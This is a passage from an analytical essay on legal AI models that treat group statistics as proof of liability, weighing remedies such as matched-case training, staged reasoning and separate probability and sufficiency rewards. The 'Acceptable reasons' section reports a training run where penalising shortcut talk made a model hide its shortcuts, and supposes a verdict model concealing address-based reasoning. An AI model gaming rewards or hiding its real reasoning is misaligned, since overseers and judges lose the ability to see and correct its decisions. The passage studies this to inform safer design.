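A developer can also build the rule into the model with written principles. The model criticises and revises its own answers against them, and the developer then trains it on the revisions. The court would then not need to include the rule in every prompt. But models can apply a principle too widely, which may be why Claude rated a statement about men and women so harshly in Vitali and Banaji's experiments. A principle that only forbade judging people by their group could make the model refuse to report the 80%. The principle should require the model to give the probability accurately and then say separately whether the evidence is enough.

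### Training on matched cases

Lawyers could write pairs of files like those in the proposed test and label each file as sufficient or insufficient under the law of a named place. A developer would then fine-tune a model by training it further on this small, specialised set of examples. Because both files in a pair give the same probability, the model cannot label both correctly by applying a probability threshold. It has to use some other difference between them, ideally the kind of evidence.

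The nearest attempt is *Beyond Guilt* (2024), which tried to stop legal models from assigning a charge to every defendant. A language model rewrote guilty cases so that the defendant was innocent, and the researchers checked the results by hand and used them for fine-tuning. This made the models' predictions more accurate, especially for innocent defendants.

Jeong and Lee later found that the improvement did not carry over well to other cases. A model fine-tuned on the rewritten cases wrongly convicted 9% of innocent defendants in similar cases, 48% in a second set made the same way from other cases, and 83% in the real Korean acquittals. Jeong and Lee blame artificial clues in the rewritten text. The change of country may explain part of the 83%, but it does not explain the 48%. Wang and colleagues' matched pairs had the same weakness, so lawyers should base at least some of the training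 files on real cases and vary how they write the rest.

General legal training is no substitute for training on matched cases. Lu and colleagues compared three legal models with general models of the same size. One legal model did worse on every measure. Another, LegalOne, recognised all three reasons for dropping a case better than the general model did, but was worse at recognising cases that went ahead. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, point out that training on legal texts doesn't help a model decide whether a certain person was in a certain place at a certain time. Matched cases would instead teach the model what counts as enough evidence, which is a legal question.

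### Reasoning in stages

A court system could split a case into its elements and require a citation from the file for each finding. In Mrs Brown's case, the model would cite X-rays for her injury and the police report for the driver's speed. It could cite only the table of fleet shares for the claim that the bus belonged to Blue Bus. A second step would check whether that claim had any cited evidence other than group frequencies, and would find none.

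Dividing the reasoning into stages is not enough by itself. Jeong and Lee had a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, first list who did what to whom and with what intent. It then decided whether the act met the definition of the crime, whether anything justified it, and whether the defendant was responsible for it. In another version, the model also played a defence lawyer and argued against each finding before settling on it. The table compares both versions with the fine-tuned model.

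| Method | Innocent convicted, rewritten cases | Guilty acquitted, rewritten cases | Innocent convicted, real cases | Guilty acquitted, real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 9% | 27% | 83% | 50% |
| List and stages | 53% | 4% | 84% | 10% |
| List, stages and defence lawyer | 11% | 34% | 17% | 31% |

The defence lawyer greatly reduced wrongful convictions but increased wrongful acquittals. Replacing the lawyer with a neutral critic did not help. The results also depended on the model. On the real cases, adding the lawyer barely changed GPT-4.1 mini's rate of wrongful convictions (from 60% to 58%), lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 77% to 62%, and raised Llama 3.1 8B's from 37% to 46%. None of these cases was about statistical proof. A lawyer for Blue Bus would at least have an obvious argument, since the only evidence against the company is its share of the buses.

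A program can check that the cited items exist. In *TenetBench* (2026), an AI judge had to quote the part of an answer that broke a rule of professional ethics. Of 1,343 quotations, 85 did not appear in the answer at all. An exact search would have rejected many more, mostly because the judge left out formatting symbols, so a court's program would need to allow for such differences.

But a genuine quotation may not support the finding, or may not have influenced it. Mistakes can also pass from one stage to the next. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier check could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence. If the first stage wrongly records that a witness identified the bus, later stages may accept the error even though the witness's statement is in the file.

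### Removing group traits

A clerk or a program could delete the defendant's ethnicity, address and old convictions before the model reads the file. This prevents the model from using those facts, but other facts may reveal the same group. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note in *Man and Machine* that American risk assessment tools leave out race but usually include age, and that Black defendants tend to be younger than white ones. In a case file, every quotation from a defendant's police interview could reveal his group through his dialect.

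Deleting a trait can also make an assessment less fair or less accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research showing that tools that don't use gender may overestimate how likely women are to reoffend. In a trial, a trait is sometimes evidence about the crime. If a witness saw a tall man with a beard, the model's input should include whether the defendant is tall and has a beard. A sensible filter would keep the traits that other evidence refers to and remove the rest.

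This remedy helps with unstated assumptions about people, but it does little in the Blue Bus case, where Mrs Brown offered the fleet share as evidence. Removing the fleet share would also prevent the model from combining it properly with a witness's testimony.

### Allowing "not proved"

A model that has to say whether a blue or a red bus hit Mrs Brown will naturally choose blue. It needs a third answer, that the evidence does not establish whose bus it was. But as Linna and Linna explain, judges must decide every case, and rules on the burden of proof determine who wins when the evidence is insufficient. Because Mrs Brown has to prove her claim, the system would have to turn that third answer into a recommendation against her.

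Models vary greatly in how well they use such an answer. On Lu and colleagues' full set of 4,630 cases, F1 for insufficient evidence ranged from 0.02 for a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, to 0.83 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Lu and colleagues also tried to improve a small model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it when its answer matched the prosecutors' decision. Before training, the model found 24% of the cases with insufficient evidence, and was right 64% of the times it gave that answer. After training on a set in which 55% of cases had insufficient evidence, it found 91% of such cases but was right only 8% of the times it gave that answer. It had mostly learned to give the answer more often, in effect adopting a base rate from its training set, which is the habit the third answer was supposed to prevent.

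Penalties for false convictions don't teach the rule either. Suppose a model gets 1 point for a correct conviction, loses 9 for a false one, and gets nothing for "not proved". By the same calculation as in the first section, it should convict whenever the probability of guilt exceeds 0.9, so it should still convict the prisoner in the yard, whose probability of guilt is 99%. A larger penalty would raise the threshold, but a threshold high enough to prevent his conviction would also prevent one based on eyewitness testimony that gives the same 99%. To teach the difference, the reward has to depend on the kind of evidence as well as the outcome.

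### Acceptable reasons for the same verdict

A developer might try to penalise a model whenever its reasoning relies on a group frequency, but Google's experience suggests that this could backfire. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways to get a high score without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

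*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any released model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. If that means 126 shortcuts for every 100 at the start, the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change.

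Something similar could happen with verdicts. Suppose a developer rewards a model for matching past convictions and penalizes it whenever its reasoning mentions where the defendant lives. In the burglary case from the previous section, a model that would have convicted the man from the estate because of his address can avoid the penalty by not convicting him, or by convicting him anyway and writing only about the dark jacket the neighbour saw. If the past verdict was guilty, writing about the jacket earns the full reward, so training favours it. The judge would then read individualized reasons for a recommendation that depended on the address. Without the penalty, the model might have mentioned the address in its reasoning, and the judge or the defence could have objected.

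Google's result comes from one small run on a different kind of task, so we can't infer from it how likely the same result is in a court system. It is still a good reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer could instead test the model on several versions of a file, and reward it when its recommendation changes after the sighting of the jacket is removed but stays the same when only the address changes. A model can't pass that check just by writing better reasons. Required citations call for the same caution, because rewarding good ones could teach a model to find a citation for any recommendation.

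### What the remedies could cost

A model trained on hundreds of files in which a percentage is not enough may learn to reject statistical proof altogether, even a very rare DNA match or sound studies of a drug's risks. The training files therefore need plenty of cases in which statistics are enough, like the test's controls. Combining remedies can also make a model acquit too often. When Jeong and Lee added the defence lawyer to the model fine-tuned on rewritten cases, it acquitted 99.6% of the guilty defendants in the second set.

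The law also differs from place to place, for example on whether a DNA match alone can support a conviction. Linna and Linna list many other differences a legal AI system would have to get right, such as whether a supreme court's rulings bind all lower courts. A model trained on labels from one country's lawyers could therefore mislead a court in another. One solution would be to train the model only to recognise when a group frequency is all that connects a defendant with an act, which does not depend on local law. Each court's instructions could then set out the legal consequence.

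Finally, training could make the model's probabilities less accurate. If a model learns to report 50% for Blue Bus because the company should win, its average reward in the forecasting example falls from −0.16 to −0.25. It may also ignore the fleet share when it should combine that share with a witness's testimony, and so underestimate a stronger case.

To avoid this, a developer could ask the model for two answers and reward them separately. The model would earn the forecasting reward for its probability and a second reward when its judgment of whether the evidence is sufficient matches the lawyers' label. In Mrs Brown's case, the best response would then be to answer both "80%" and "not proved". This removes the conflict in principle, but training one answer might still affect the other.

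### Is a judge's review enough?

Official guidance relies on human judges to catch mistakes like these. The best evidence on how judges respond to AI advice comes from studies of tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed this research, most of it American, and found little sign that judges rely on the tools too much. In the first randomized field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who saw a tool's recommendation followed it 70% of the time. That figure overstates the tool's influence, because some judges would have made the same decision anyway. Their error rates on reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence declined over time.

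This eases the worry that judges will obey blindly, but when judges override advice, they often do so in the wrong cases. In Virginia, when judges departed from the tool's advice, Black offenders tended to get longer sentences. Another study compared the bail decisions of 62 judges with an algorithm's. The judges who did worse than the algorithm gave too much weight to a group trait, as a model might. They were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although that address was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

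Judges may also weigh evidence as a model does. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an experiment in which judges committed the base rate fallacy. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that small formulas could largely capture the decisions of the judges it studied. A judge who already gives a prior record a fixed weight may not notice when a model does the same.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review excluded studies of AI-written documents, so its results can't show whether judges would resist a language model's memo. A judge can see that a risk score is statistical, but this is much harder to see in a memo. The mock jurors who accepted a computer program's conclusion about Blue Bus are a reason for concern. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) argues that the confidence implied by a "high-risk" label is often far lower than people may assume, and the phrase "a strong case" in a memo could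 mislead readers in the same way.

The memo could make review easier by listing, for each disputed claim, every item that connects the defendant with the act, and marking those that are only group frequencies. A judge could check that list against the file in a few minutes and would quickly see that Mrs Brown's only evidence is the fleet share. But the judge could not detect a frequency that the model drew from its training and left out of the memo. Only comparing many altered files can reveal that, so someone has to do this before the court starts using the model.
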